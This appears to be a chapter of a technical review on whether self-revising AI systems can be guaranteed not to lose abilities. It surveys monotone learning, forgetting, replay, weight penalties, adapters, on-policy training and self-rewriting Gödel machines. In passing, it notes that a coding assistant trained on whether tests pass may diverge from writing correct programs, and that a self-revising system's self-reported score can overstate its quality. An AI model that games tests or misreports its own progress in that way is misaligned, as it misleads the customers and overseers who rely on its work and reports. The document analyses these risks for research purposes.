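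Zhang and colleagues prove that GUARD's recorded score never falls, but this is only the average score the system gives itself on a fixed set of practice tasks. The result follows almost directly from the acceptance rule, which rejects any edit that lowers that average. They also derive a limit on how much luck could have inflated the score, but acknowledge that their tests contain too few tasks for the limit to be informative.

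## Can a learner be guaranteed not to get worse as more data of the same kind arrive?

A developer can guarantee this for a learner that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. But the guarantee covers only the learner's average error, and the known way of achieving it wastes most of the training data.

Many standard learning methods can get worse as they receive more data, even when the task distribution never changes and every example is an independent random draw from it. This is the easiest setting in which to ask for quality that never decreases, because there is no new kind of work to interfere with the old.

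### Learning curves that rise

A learning curve plots a learner's expected error on unseen examples against the number of examples it has trained on. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) averages this error over all possible training sets of a given size. An unlucky batch of data can therefore make a single run worse while the curve keeps falling.

In some cases, a learner's expected error halves with each additional training example. Suppose a learner has to tell apart two equally common kinds of input that look nothing alike, and it copies the label of the most similar training example. It mislabels an input only if all n training examples belong to the other kind, so its expected error is 1/2ⁿ, or 50% with one example, 25% with two and about 0.1% with ten.

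Other curves rise, including one in the review from a simple example in which a learner estimates a coin's chance of heads. The learner starts by treating every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates this belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. After h heads in n flips, it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). Its loss on the next flip is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up.

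Suppose the coin is in fact fair. Before any flips the learner predicts heads with probability 1/2, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.693, which is the best possible. After one flip it predicts either 2/3 or 1/3, and its expected loss is

−½ ln(2/3) − ½ ln(1/3) = 0.752.

After two flips the expected loss is 0.765. It then falls to 0.732 after ten flips and returns to 0.693 only in the limit, as the number of flips goes to infinity. The learner started with the right answer by luck, and the random results of the first few flips moved its estimate away from that answer.

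Viering and Loog also describe patterns that matter more in practice. One is "peaking", in which the error of a classic linear classifier rises to a maximum when the number of training examples is close to the number of measurements in each input. At that point the method divides by many small, badly estimated quantities. Deep networks can show a similar peak. Adjusting the method to prefer simpler models often removes the peak.

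In "dipping", the error falls at first, then rises and never recovers. This can happen when none of the available models fits the problem and training minimizes a stand-in for the error that people care about. With a few examples, the learner may happen to find a good rule, but with more it settles on whichever rule is best for the stand-in. A coding assistant has the same kind of mismatch if it trains on whether tests pass but its customers want correct programs.

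### A conjecture from 1996

A learner is monotone if, for every data distribution, its expected error never rises as more data arrive. A learner that ignores the data and always makes the same predictions is monotone, because its expected error is fixed. In their 1996 textbook *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi therefore also asked for consistency, which means that for every distribution the learner's expected error approaches the lowest that any predictor could achieve. They conjectured that no consistent learner is monotone.

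Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monotone Learning* why it seemed plausible that a consistent learner would sometimes get worse with more data. Such a learner must be able to approximate any pattern, so it has to keep trying more complicated models as data arrive, and some of those could easily make it worse for a while.

One remedy is to test each new model before using it. Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, built a wrapper that does this for any classifier. In each round, the wrapper receives a new batch of examples and sets part of it aside. It trains a new model on all the other examples received so far, then compares that model with the best earlier one on the examples it set aside. Those examples join the training data for later rounds. The wrapper switches to the new model only if it is significantly better in a statistical test.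 The developer chooses the test's error rate α, the chance of switching when the new model is no better.

They prove that a run of n rounds never gets worse with probability at least (1 − α)ⁿ. With α at 5% and 40 rounds, this lower bound is only 13%. It assumes the worst case, in which every new model is worse than the old one. The wrapper did much better in experiments. On images of handwritten digits, an ordinary learner got worse in 27% of rounds and the wrapper in fewer than 1%.

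The wrapper can also get stuck on an old model by rejecting better ones. Its test counts only the examples on which exactly one of the two models is right. If the models were equally good, the chance that the new one would be right on all k of these is 1/2ᵏ, which is below 5% only when k is at least five. The digit experiment set aside 20 pictures per round, so a new model had to be right on at least five of them, a quarter, that the old one got wrong. A model that was better by a few percentage points would rarely pass. Viering and colleagues suggest using larger test batches in later rounds.

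A learner that avoids getting worse does not necessarily have a lower average error. The wrapper's error averaged 41% over the whole digit experiment, about the same as the ordinary learner's 42%. Another learner, which used its spare examples to tune the strength of its bias toward simple models, got worse in 45% of rounds, but its error averaged 35%.

The wrapper's guarantee also applies to single runs, whereas the 1996 question was about the expected curve. On two artificial problems, the wrapper almost never got worse within a run, yet its average curve did not fall steadily. Rare bad switches can raise the average even when most runs never get worse.

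According to Bousquet and colleagues, Vladimir Pestov disproved the conjecture in 2021 for problems with two categories. His rule divides the space of possible inputs into cells and predicts the majority label in each. At widely spaced sample sizes, it uses the data to decide whether to split each cell further. It splits a cell only under very strict conditions, so it needs huge increases in data between stages. Pestov gives no explicit formula for the size of these increases.

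### Paying for mistakes in advance

Bousquet and colleagues then proved a much more general result. They showed how to convert any learner that sorts inputs into a finite number of categories to a monotone one with similar performance. The conversion only requires running the original learner, not knowing how it works.

To see the difficulty, suppose the current model has error L₀ and a new one, trained on more data, has a higher error L₁. A test on a finite sample has some probability p of favoring the worse model. The expected error after the test is then

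(1 − p)L₀ + pL₁,

which is higher than L₀ unless p is zero. A wrapper that never switches avoids this but never learns. However careful the test, a wrapper that can switch at all will sometimes raise the expected error.

Their solution is to make the system slightly worse than it needs to be at the start, then remove this handicap little by little. Each step lowers the expected error by at least as much as a bad switch could raise it.

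With two categories, the construction divides the data into blocks of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on. At each stage it trains a candidate model on the earlier blocks and uses the next block to decide whether to adopt it. If the adopted model seems to be wrong more than half the time, the system reverses its answers, which brings the expected error down to 50% or less. Finally, it adds noise. With probability 1/(2√n), where n is the size of the latest test block, it picks at random between the model and its opposite, which gives an error of 50% on average.

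Take a current model with a 20% error. When the test block has 64 examples, the noise has probability 6.25%, so the system's expected error is

0.9375 × 20% + 0.0625 × 50% = 21.88%.

With the next block, of 256 examples, the probability of noise halves to 3.125%, which would lower the expected error to 20.94% if the model stayed the same. The test is strict enough that the chance of switching to a worse model is also at most 3.125%. Even if that model is no better than guessing, the switch adds at most 0.03125 × (50% − 20.94%), or 0.91 points, to the expected error. The expected error is therefore at most 21.85%, just below the previous 21.88%.

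Without the reversal step, a model could be wrong more than half the time. Noise would improve such a model, so removing the noise would make the system worse. With more than two categories, the construction shifts every label by the same number of places in the list of categories and uses the shift that fits best.

This method uses far more data than an ordinary learner would. The theorem compares the monotone version, given m examples, with the original learner given as few as m/30 − 1. For example, with 2,388 examples the system uses a model trained on at most 85 of them. It uses 256 to test the candidate and 256 to decide whether to reverse it, and leaves the remaining 1,791 unused until there are enough for another stage. The system doesn't change between stages, so its expected error stays the same.

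The test is also very strict. A candidate has to beat the current model by about 32 percentage points on 256 examples, 8.6 points on 4,096 examples and 2.3 points on 65,536. The theorem is therefore valuable mainly as proof that monotone learning is possible. In 2022, Bousquet and colleagues left open whether a monotone learner can match the best possible learning rates, and whether the result extends to other measures of loss.

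The theorem also doesn't carry over easily to a coding assistant. The construction can turn a bad classifier into a tolerable one by systematically changing its labels, but no comparable operation turns wrong programs into right ones. A developer could use the theorem for a component that sorts bug reports into ten types, but not for the part that writes repairs.

The more recent *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (Li, Zhang and Li, 2025) claims that a much simpler method, choosing the model with the fewest errors on the training data, is already monotone. It proves that an upper limit on the error falls as data accumulate, but the error itself can still rise beneath a falling limit, as Viering and Loog had already warned. With a million candidate models and 150 examples, the limit is at least 44 percentage points above the best achievable error, so the actual error could rise considerably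 without exceeding it.

### When free information cannot hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good reached a similar conclusion without any testing or noise. He argued that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that reasons correctly about it. Viering and Loog call this the total evidence theorem.

Suppose a coding assistant estimates a 60% chance that a failure came from the database and a 40% chance that it came from the network, and it has time for only one repair. If it repairs the database, it expects to succeed 60% of the time. If it can first read a log that points to the true cause 80% of the time, it can follow the log and expect to succeed 80% of the time. If the log were right only 55% of the time, repairing the database would still be the better choice whichever cause the log pointed to, so the assistant would ignore the log and still expect to succeed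 60% of the time.

The general argument is short. Let x be what the agent may observe, a an action and U(a) its utility. Then

Σ P(x) maxₐ E[U(a) | x] ≥ maxₐ Σ P(x) E[U(a) | x] = maxₐ E[U(a)].

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each observation, while on the right it must pick one action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent can still choose that same action for every observation.

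The argument assumes that getting the information takes no resources and doesn't change the problem. It also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action. Most importantly, the expectation uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the assistant believes the log is right 80% of the time but it is right only 30% of the time, following it cuts the success rate from 60% to 30%.

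This explains how the coin learner could get worse even though it followed Bayes' rule. Averaged over all the coins it considered possible, its expected loss falls from 0.693 to 0.637 after one flip. For a coin that always lands heads, it falls to 0.405. For the fair coin it rises, but the gains on other coins outweigh that rise. The Bayesian guarantee therefore holds on average over problems as well as over training sets, and the learner may still get worse on a developer's particular problem.

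A wrong model of the data can do more harm. Viering and Loog report an example by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen in which about half the data followed the learner's assumptions and the rest all lay at a single point. As more data arrived, the error of Bayesian linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line, rose to a broad peak and then fell.

### Forgetting as inconsistent prediction

Bayes' rule is also central to a recent theory of forgetting that doesn't need a list of old tasks. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a learner's predictions are consistent over time. A learner that trains on data it already expects gains no new information, so any average change in its predictions must come from losing information.

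To apply this, one copies the learner many times and lets each copy generate k training examples from its own predictions and learn from them. The propensity to forget is

Γₖ = D(q ‖ qₖ*),

where q is the learner's original distribution of predictions about future data, qₖ* is the average over the copies after k such updates, and D measures how far apart they are. A value of zero means that the learner is consistent.

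The Bayesian coin learner passes the test because its average prediction stays the same after a simulated flip. After one head, it predicts heads with probability 2/3. If it then simulates another flip, it gets heads two thirds of the time and moves to 3/4, and gets tails one third of the time and moves to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A learner that uses only the last flip and gives a 90% chance to a repeat fails the test. After a head, it predicts heads with probability 0.9, but its average prediction after one simulated flip is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It forgets because each update discards everything before the latest flip.

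Sanati and colleagues prove that every exact Bayesian learner has a propensity of zero, even though its beliefs change with each observation. The proof requires the learner to update exactly by Bayes' rule and to average its predictions over all its hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. The learner's present state must also contain everything from the past that matters for its predictions. Common approximations to Bayes' rule don't meet the first condition, and exact updating is infeasible for a network with billions of weights.

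They estimated the propensity to forget in small neural networks. It was above zero in every task they tried, even when the data distribution never changed, and it rose sharply when a network moved to a new task. In one test they varied momentum, a setting that carries part of each training step over into the next. Forgetting increased with momentum, but training was most efficient at the fairly high value of 0.9. They conclude that learners that only approximate Bayes' rule can benefit from some forgetting.

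The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Efficiency here means how quickly the loss fell on the training data, not how well the network did on new data. The results also don't show a consistent trade-off, since larger training batches both reduced forgetting and improved efficiency. In a network learning to balance a pole on a cart, forgetting rose and fell with the training loss, but this correlation can't establish the paper's interpretation that the network was deliberately managing what to keep.

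A propensity of zero also doesn't mean that a system keeps its abilities. A learner that never updates scores zero, but a classifier also scores zero after someone swaps its output labels, even though it now gets every answer wrong. Its users would call that a loss of ability, and it counts as knowledge loss under the broader definition, which includes lost access.

The averaging hides another danger for systems that train on their own output. Suppose the coin learner starts with no data and treats a long series of its own simulated flips as real. Each copy becomes confident, without any evidence, in a particular chance of heads, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average prediction over all the copies stays at 1/2, so the measure records no forgetting.

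### What one unchanging distribution leaves out

The construction by Bousquet and colleagues guarantees aggregate monotonicity on average over training sets, and the wrapper by Viering and colleagues guarantees it with a stated probability for a single run. Neither guarantees per-task retention, because both guarantees apply only to total error on the distribution. A classifier that sorts bug reports could get much worse at recognizing a rare type and still satisfy either guarantee if it improved enough on the common types.

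The guarantees also require examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution, and self-revising systems tend to break this condition themselves. An assistant that trains on its own repairs changes its training data whenever it changes, and customers may bring it different work once they notice what it does well. A revision that lowered total error on the old mix of jobs may then raise it on the new mix. Preventing this requires guarantees that hold across different tasks.

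## What would it take to keep everything when the tasks change?

To be sure of never forgetting, a system has to remember both the weights it chose and which others would have worked, because the next task may rule out its choice. In the worst case, this takes more memory with every task, and finding weights that suit all the tasks can take an impractical amount of computation. Developers therefore use approximations, which reduce knowledge loss but rarely rule it out.

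### Staying where every task works

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, describe the problem in terms of overlapping sets. Each task has a criterion, such as an error rate below 5%, and the weight settings that meet it form the task's acceptable set. A system never forgets if, after every task, its weights lie in the intersection of the acceptable sets for all the tasks so far. This is per-task retention, so the system may still lose single answers as long as it continues to meet each task's criterion.

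The two-weight model solves task A, which requires an output of 1 on the input (1, 0), whenever w₁ = 1. On a graph with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis, these weights form a vertical line. The model solves task B, which requires an output of 0 on the input (1, 1), whenever w₁ + w₂ = 0. These weights form a sloping line. The lines cross only at (1, −1), so only that pair of weights solves both tasks. If each output may be off by up to 0.1, the lines widen into strips, which overlap in a small parallelogram around that point.

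Ordinary training carries forward only a single point, here (1, 0), which is too little information. Suppose the first task had instead been A′, which requires an output of 0 on the input (0, 1). This holds whenever w₂ = 0, so (1, 0) solves A′ as well. When B arrives, a learner that started with A should move to (1, −1), but one that started with A′ should move to (0, 0). A learner that remembers only (1, 0) will make the same move in both cases and must fail in at least one, so it also needs to remember which line of solutions its first task allowed.

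Knoblauch and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call perfect memory. They group together all the weights that no possible task could tell apart. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one member of every group that still works on all the tasks so far. It needs this because if it lost track of one of these groups, later tasks could rule out every other group, and the learner would miss the only solution left. The proof assumes that for any group, some finite series of tasks can rule out all the others, and that the learner's memory holds no weights that earlier tasks have ruled out.

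A short description can be enough to reconstruct a set without listing its members. The equation w₁ = 1, for example, describes all of the infinitely many points on the line for task A. Nobody has a comparably short description of the corresponding set for a large neural network.

### Why the search can be hard

Even a learner with perfect memory has to find a point in the intersection of the acceptable sets. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard when those sets can take certain complicated shapes. No known algorithm efficiently solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

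The difficulty may come from the number of possible combinations, which grows exponentially with the number of tasks. A neural network's acceptable set for a task can consist of several separate regions, and a joint solution must lie in one region for each task. If each of 20 tasks has two regions, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and perhaps only one has a point common to all its regions. With 40 tasks there are about a trillion combinations.

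Knoblauch and colleagues argue that even a linear model can produce hard cases, because limiting each of its errors makes the acceptable set a polytope, a shape with flat sides. That claim looks too strong, because a learner that stores every error limit as an inequality can find weights that satisfy them all by linear programming, which has efficient algorithms. The hardness may therefore depend on how the learner describes the sets. Hard cases are more plausible for neural networks, whose acceptable sets are far more complicated.

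The theorem is also a worst-case result. It implies that some sequences of tasks are hard, but the tasks a coding assistant gets may not be among them. It applies only to a learner that must meet the criterion on every task, after every revision, whatever tasks arrive. A method that succeeds 99% of the time, or that loses at most a small fixed amount, could still be practical. Many NP-hard problems have fast approximate algorithms with proven guarantees. In 2020, Knoblauch and colleagues noted that nobody had tried to derive such an algorithm for continual learning.

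### How much memory it takes

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, worked out how many bits a learner needs. Their learner meets k tasks in order. During each task it may draw as many examples as it likes, but it can take only the contents of its memory to the next one. At the end, its error on every task must be at most ε. A single rule fits all the tasks, so the tasks never conflict. Even so, for some families of rules the learner needs a number of bits proportional to at least

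k × d × b / ε.

Here b is the number of bits in one input, and d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated a family of rules is. The memory needed grows in proportion to the number of tasks. A learner could do as well, apart from a logarithmic factor, by storing about d/ε examples of each task. The bound covers everything the system carries forward, including its weights, so no system of fixed size can handle an unlimited series of such tasks.

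The proof uses a guessing game in which Alice stands for the earlier tasks, Bob for the last task, and their messages for the learner's memory. Alice holds one number from a long list and sends a message to Bob, who holds half of the remaining numbers. Bob then sends a message to Charlie. Charlie receives one number, which is either Alice's or one of Bob's, and has to decide whose it is. He can succeed reliably only if Alice reveals something about her number or Bob sends a very long message about his. In the next version of the game, Alice holds many numbers from separate lists and doesn't know which list Charlie's number will come from. She has to reveal something about each of them, so her message grows with every number she holds.

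A learner that can go through the whole sequence several times needs much less memory. Chen and colleagues give a method that makes c passes and whose memory grows roughly as (k/ε)^(2/c) × d × b. For k = 100 tasks and an error limit ε of 1%, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, four passes take 100 × d × b bits and eight take 10 × d × b, compared with 10,000 × d × b for one pass. They see this as a reason to favor replay, which also revisits old tasks. But stored examples count as memory, so a coding assistant gets the full saving only when customers bring back the old kinds of job.

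### A learner that never forgets

*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) shows that a learner can avoid forgetting if at least one set of weights achieves the lowest possible loss on every task. The learner keeps every set of weights that is best for the first task. For each later task, it searches only the sets it has kept and keeps those that are also best for the new task, so it never gets worse on an earlier one.

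In the two-weight model, the learner keeps the whole line w₁ = 1 after task A. It can store this line as the point (1, 0) and one free direction, (0, 1), in which it can move without affecting A. When B arrives, the gradient is (1, 1). The learner discards the part that would take it off the line, which leaves (0, 1). One step of size 1 then gives

(1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1),

which solves both tasks.

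For linear models like this one, the storage never grows, because each new task can only remove free directions. This is consistent with the bound by Chen and colleagues, which applies to the hardest families of rules. The storage can still be enormous. A linear model with n weights may have almost n free directions, each a list of n numbers, so a model with a billion weights could need to store about 10¹⁸ numbers. For deep networks, even finding the complete set of best weights is infeasible, which is why Peng and colleagues call their learner "ideal".

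The guarantee also fails if no single choice of weights is best for every task, as when two tasks require different outputs for the same input. If such weights do exist, Peng and colleagues prove that minimizing the total loss over all the tasks gives exactly the same set of solutions as their learner. A developer could therefore also prevent forgetting, at least on the training data, by keeping all the old data and training on it together with the new data. Most practical methods are attempts to get some of that protection with less storage or computation.

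### Replay

With replay, the gradient reflects errors on old tasks as well as new ones. Knoblauch and colleagues think their theorem explains why replay works, since stored examples let a system approximately reconstruct the old acceptable sets. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that models kept a substantial amount of their original knowledge when old data made up only 10% of the training mixture.

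Replay needs storage for its examples. *MIITA* (2026) compared methods for small language models under different storage limits. The replay methods improved considerably as the limit rose, and one of them did best when storage was practically unlimited. Under tight limits they did much worse, and the paper's own method, which stores compact corrections instead of examples, outperformed them.

For a coding assistant, storage is cheap, so computation is more likely to be the limit. If it trains on 90 new examples every night and also replays every old one, night 100 takes 100 times as much training as night 1, and the first 100 nights together take about 50 times as much as they would without replay. Replaying only ten old examples a night adds 11% to its training. But by night 100 it has 8,910 old examples, so each is replayed about once every 891 nights, and a rare skill could fade long before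 then.

*DuoCL* (2026) builds this limit into the problem. Data arrive at a fixed rate, and the model must make predictions on each batch before learning from it. The computation for training on each batch is fixed, and the number of stored examples is limited. If each batch takes more computation than is allowed, a backlog grows until it exceeds the storage limit. Replaying an old example therefore uses computation that the system could have used on a new one.

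Replay can also help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on general text and a small amount of text about a target subject. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning improved performance on the target subject as much as having up to 1.87 times the target text would. In models with eight billion weights, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

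Replay can also save computation by allowing a higher learning rate, which speeds up fine-tuning but normally increases forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that with replay they could use a high rate without significant forgetting.

### When the old data are missing

Developers who lack the original training data can have the model generate examples to replay, as Marek and colleagues did. Some developers mix original and generated examples. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes training Nemotron 3 Super, an openly available language model, on new material, some of its original training data, and examples the model generated before this further training.

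A developer still has to decide what the model should write about, since nobody can list everything it knows. Cho and colleagues tested whether replay protects abilities that it doesn't cover. A frozen copy of each model wrote questions and answers for up to four familiar kinds of test, including school mathematics and reading comprehension. The researchers mixed these into training on a new language task, then measured accuracy on four other tests. Average accuracy on those tests fell by 4.34 points without replay, fell by 3.99 with replay of one kind, and rose by 1.07 with all four kinds. The gain on the new task was almost the same every time.

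Variety therefore mattered a great deal, and aggregate monotonicity held on the four unseen tests. Per-task retention did not hold in a similar experiment with medical exam questions. With all four kinds of replay, the smallest model kept 88.7% of its previously correct answers on the unseen tests and the middle one kept 93.3%. The largest, which had four billion weights, kept 96.0%.

Self-generated replay was also less attractive when it took the place of new examples. Cho and colleagues gave one model 256 training examples and replaced 59 of the medical questions with replay. The worst fall on any unseen test shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain in medical accuracy also shrank, from 1.17 points to 0.49. These figures are uncertain because there were only two runs per condition. Kotha and Liang measured the benefit of replay for a given amount of target data, which may explain why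 it looked better in their experiments.

### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples. Like Capability-Preserving Evolution, it penalizes changes to important weights more heavily. The system has to store only the old weights and one number for the importance of each.

In the two-weight model this works perfectly if A comes first. Task A depends only on w₁, so the method protects w₁ and leaves w₂ free to drop to −1. But suppose B comes first and leaves the weights at (0, 0). The two weights matter equally to B, so both get an importance of 1. The method has no way to record that B stays solved if one weight rises while the other falls by the same amount. When A arrives, the method minimizes

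½(w₁ − 1)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at w₁ = 1/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 0. With λ = 1 the weights become (0.5, 0), and the output is off by 0.5 on both tasks. A different λ only moves error from one task to the other, and the two errors always add up to 1. Yet (1, −1) still solves both.

Knoblauch and colleagues argue more generally that such a penalty assumes a particular shape for the region where old and new acceptable sets overlap, and that the real region usually has a different shape. They cite comparisons in which replay was far more reliable than penalties, especially over many tasks. A penalty that recorded how pairs of weights interact would solve the example, but it would need a number for every pair, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ numbers for a model with a billion weights.

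### Separate weights for separate tasks

A developer can avoid interference altogether by never changing the weights that an old task uses. Progressive networks, a design from 2016, freeze the existing weights after each task and add new ones for the next. With a large language model, a developer can leave the main model frozen and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each kind of job, which takes fewer resources. GUARD did something similar with an agent's notes.

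With the right adapter loaded, the system computes exactly what it computed before, so it is certain to retain its performance on each task, apart from ordinary randomness in the outputs. Memory use grows with the number of tasks, as expected from the bound by Chen and colleagues. If each adapter is 1% of the size of the main model, 100 adapters double the storage.

The guarantee depends on choosing the right adapter. A coding assistant that loads its Python adapter for a database repair can't use what it learned about databases, even though every weight is intact. Some jobs need both adapters at once. Keeping adapters separate also prevents them from sharing improvements, so a better way of reading error messages learned in Python work won't help with database work. And if the assistant trains an old adapter further, that adapter can forget like any other network.

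Storing whole earlier models takes more memory. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing continual-learning methods, measures in megabytes everything a method stores, because researchers often compare only accuracy even though memory use varies dramatically. It identifies the growing memory needed for stored models as a major problem. For a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, 100 saved versions take 1.4 terabytes. That much disk space is affordable, but keeping all 100 versions loaded and ready to answer is not.

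### Training on the model's own outputs

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers from people or other models, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers. Training on a model's own current outputs is called "on-policy".

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained language models with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at the same level of success on the new task. With reinforcement learning, performance on older tests stayed nearly unchanged as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning it fell substantially, most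 of all in the models learning mathematics.

They attribute the difference to how far training moves the model's outputs on the new task. They measure this with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose a model sees a picture of an even digit, and any even label counts as correct. It gives 60% probability to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to odd labels. Reinforcement learning can make the model always right by removing the odd labels and keeping the proportions of the others, so that "4" gets 75% and "8" gets 25%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is then ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. If a supervised dataset happens to use the label "8" every time, the model also becomes always right, but it has to put all its probability on "8", and the divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61.

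Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under some simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the correct distribution closest to the starting one. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network that learned a task like the one above, and for 71% in the language models. They also worked out which labels would solve the small task with the least change, and trained a network on those labels with supervised learning. It forgot even less than the network trained with reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the size of the change matters more than the training algorithm.

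The same experiments give another reason to doubt penalties on weights. In the small network, changes in the weights accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting, even when each change was scaled by that weight's importance to the old task. Some small changes caused forgetting, while some large ones caused none.

Reinforcement learning usually also discourages wrong answers, but a version that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well. The coding assistant does something similar when it trains on its own successful repairs. However, *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* reports collapses with essentially the same method, even with a penalty for moving away from a reference copy. Staying close to the current model in each round of training may not stop damage from building up over many rounds. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that they tested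 only moderate-sized models, and that nobody yet knows why a shift on the new task harms old knowledge.

### Learning from demonstrations without copying them

Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade answers, but developers often have only examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on such examples without making the model imitate them directly. The same model acts as student and teacher. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also sees an expert's demonstration, and calculates the probability it would have given each word in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

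This works because a large model can follow a demonstration it has just read. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems on its own and 100% with the right demonstration in its prompt. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a supervised fine-tuned model did (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26).

The table shows results for three skills, each learned separately. Before training, the model averaged 65.5% on the older tests, which cover abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and programming.

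| New skill | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Older tests after fine-tuning | Older tests after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Self-distillation did better than supervised fine-tuning on every new skill and almost eliminated the fall in the average score. But the average hides a larger loss in instruction following, which fell from 74.3% to 66.8% after the science training, while programming rose from 65.8% to 68.9%. Supervised fine-tuning cut instruction following to 35.3%. When one model learned all three skills in turn, self-distillation kept the earlier skills while supervised fine-tuning lost them. That test covered only three skills, which is very few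 for a system that revises itself every night.

The method can also teach a model new facts. The researchers trained the model on questions about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It then got every detail right on 89% of test questions, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed international aid, the scores were 98% and 80%.

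Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a capable model. On the science task, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a model of three billion weights, but better by four and seven points with models of seven and 14 billion. When the student served as its own teacher, small random errors fed back into training and made it unstable, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a slowly updated average of the student's weights as the teacher instead. They acknowledge that some loss of old abilities remains.

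A proof in *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) suggests why the method helps. The paper treats reasoning as a path through a network of statements, where easy steps rephrase a statement and hard steps introduce a new idea. The teacher gets a hint that names only the hard steps, so training changes the model only at the points where those steps begin. Supervised training on a complete solution changes the model at every point along the path, including at easy steps that may need to be different for another task.

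In this model, self-distillation can learn a series of tasks without forgetting, while supervised training can overwrite earlier ones. The proof relies on strong assumptions: the inputs clearly show which task is which, similar tasks never need different hard steps from the same point, and the original model is already good at the easy steps. Real tasks may violate any of these. Self-distillation also preserves some of the model's initial errors, because it leaves most of the model's behavior unchanged.

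### Does any method guarantee no loss?

Of the methods developers can use today, only separate frozen weights guarantee that a system keeps its performance on each task, and only while it picks the right weights. The ideal learner gives a guarantee for linear models when the tasks share a solution, and Uemura and Suzuki give one for their simplified model of reasoning. Neither guarantee covers a real language model that takes on whatever work customers bring.

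Replay is the best-supported way to reduce loss, with evidence from theory and from experiments on many kinds of model. On-policy training is almost as promising when the model is large enough, and it needs no old data. The two address different causes, so it makes sense to combine them, although the combination could still lose individual answers. Penalties on weights are the weakest option because they record too little about what the old tasks require.

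A developer could also keep a frozen version of the coding assistant and send it the few jobs that the assistant must never get worse at. The other jobs can share weights that keep learning, and the developer can use replay to limit forgetting and test each revision before deploying it.

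## Can a system test its own revisions and keep only those that lose nothing?

A system can protect every task on a list that it can rerun, but only those tasks, and only as far as the test results are reliable. In the simplest scheme, the system saves a copy of its current version, proposes a revision and runs an acceptance test to decide whether to keep it. If the revision fails, the system restores the saved copy. If the test rejects every revision that fails a listed task the current version solves, and each task gives the same result on every run, then no accepted revision can lose a solved task on the list, so per-task retention holds there.

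Rollback restores only what the developer saved. If the coding assistant works from a bad rewrite of its notes for a week, restoring the old page takes a second, but it also removes a week of good notes and can't undo the faulty repairs that customers have already installed. With robots, the harm can be physical. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that every update should pass. They also report that developers increasingly put changes in small, removable modules. But they found that existing systems don't explicitly enforce a rule that safety-critical abilities may never get worse.

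### Proof before change

The strictest acceptance test is a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. One part of the program works on its tasks and another searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and its utility function, such as the expected sum of all future rewards. The searcher looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

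making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is.

The proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile, because the program would keep searching if left as it is. Once the program has a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

If the axioms are true, no rewrite lowers the machine's expected utility across all tasks. The machine can still lose individual skills, because it would drop a rarely needed one if it could prove that the time saved was worth more.

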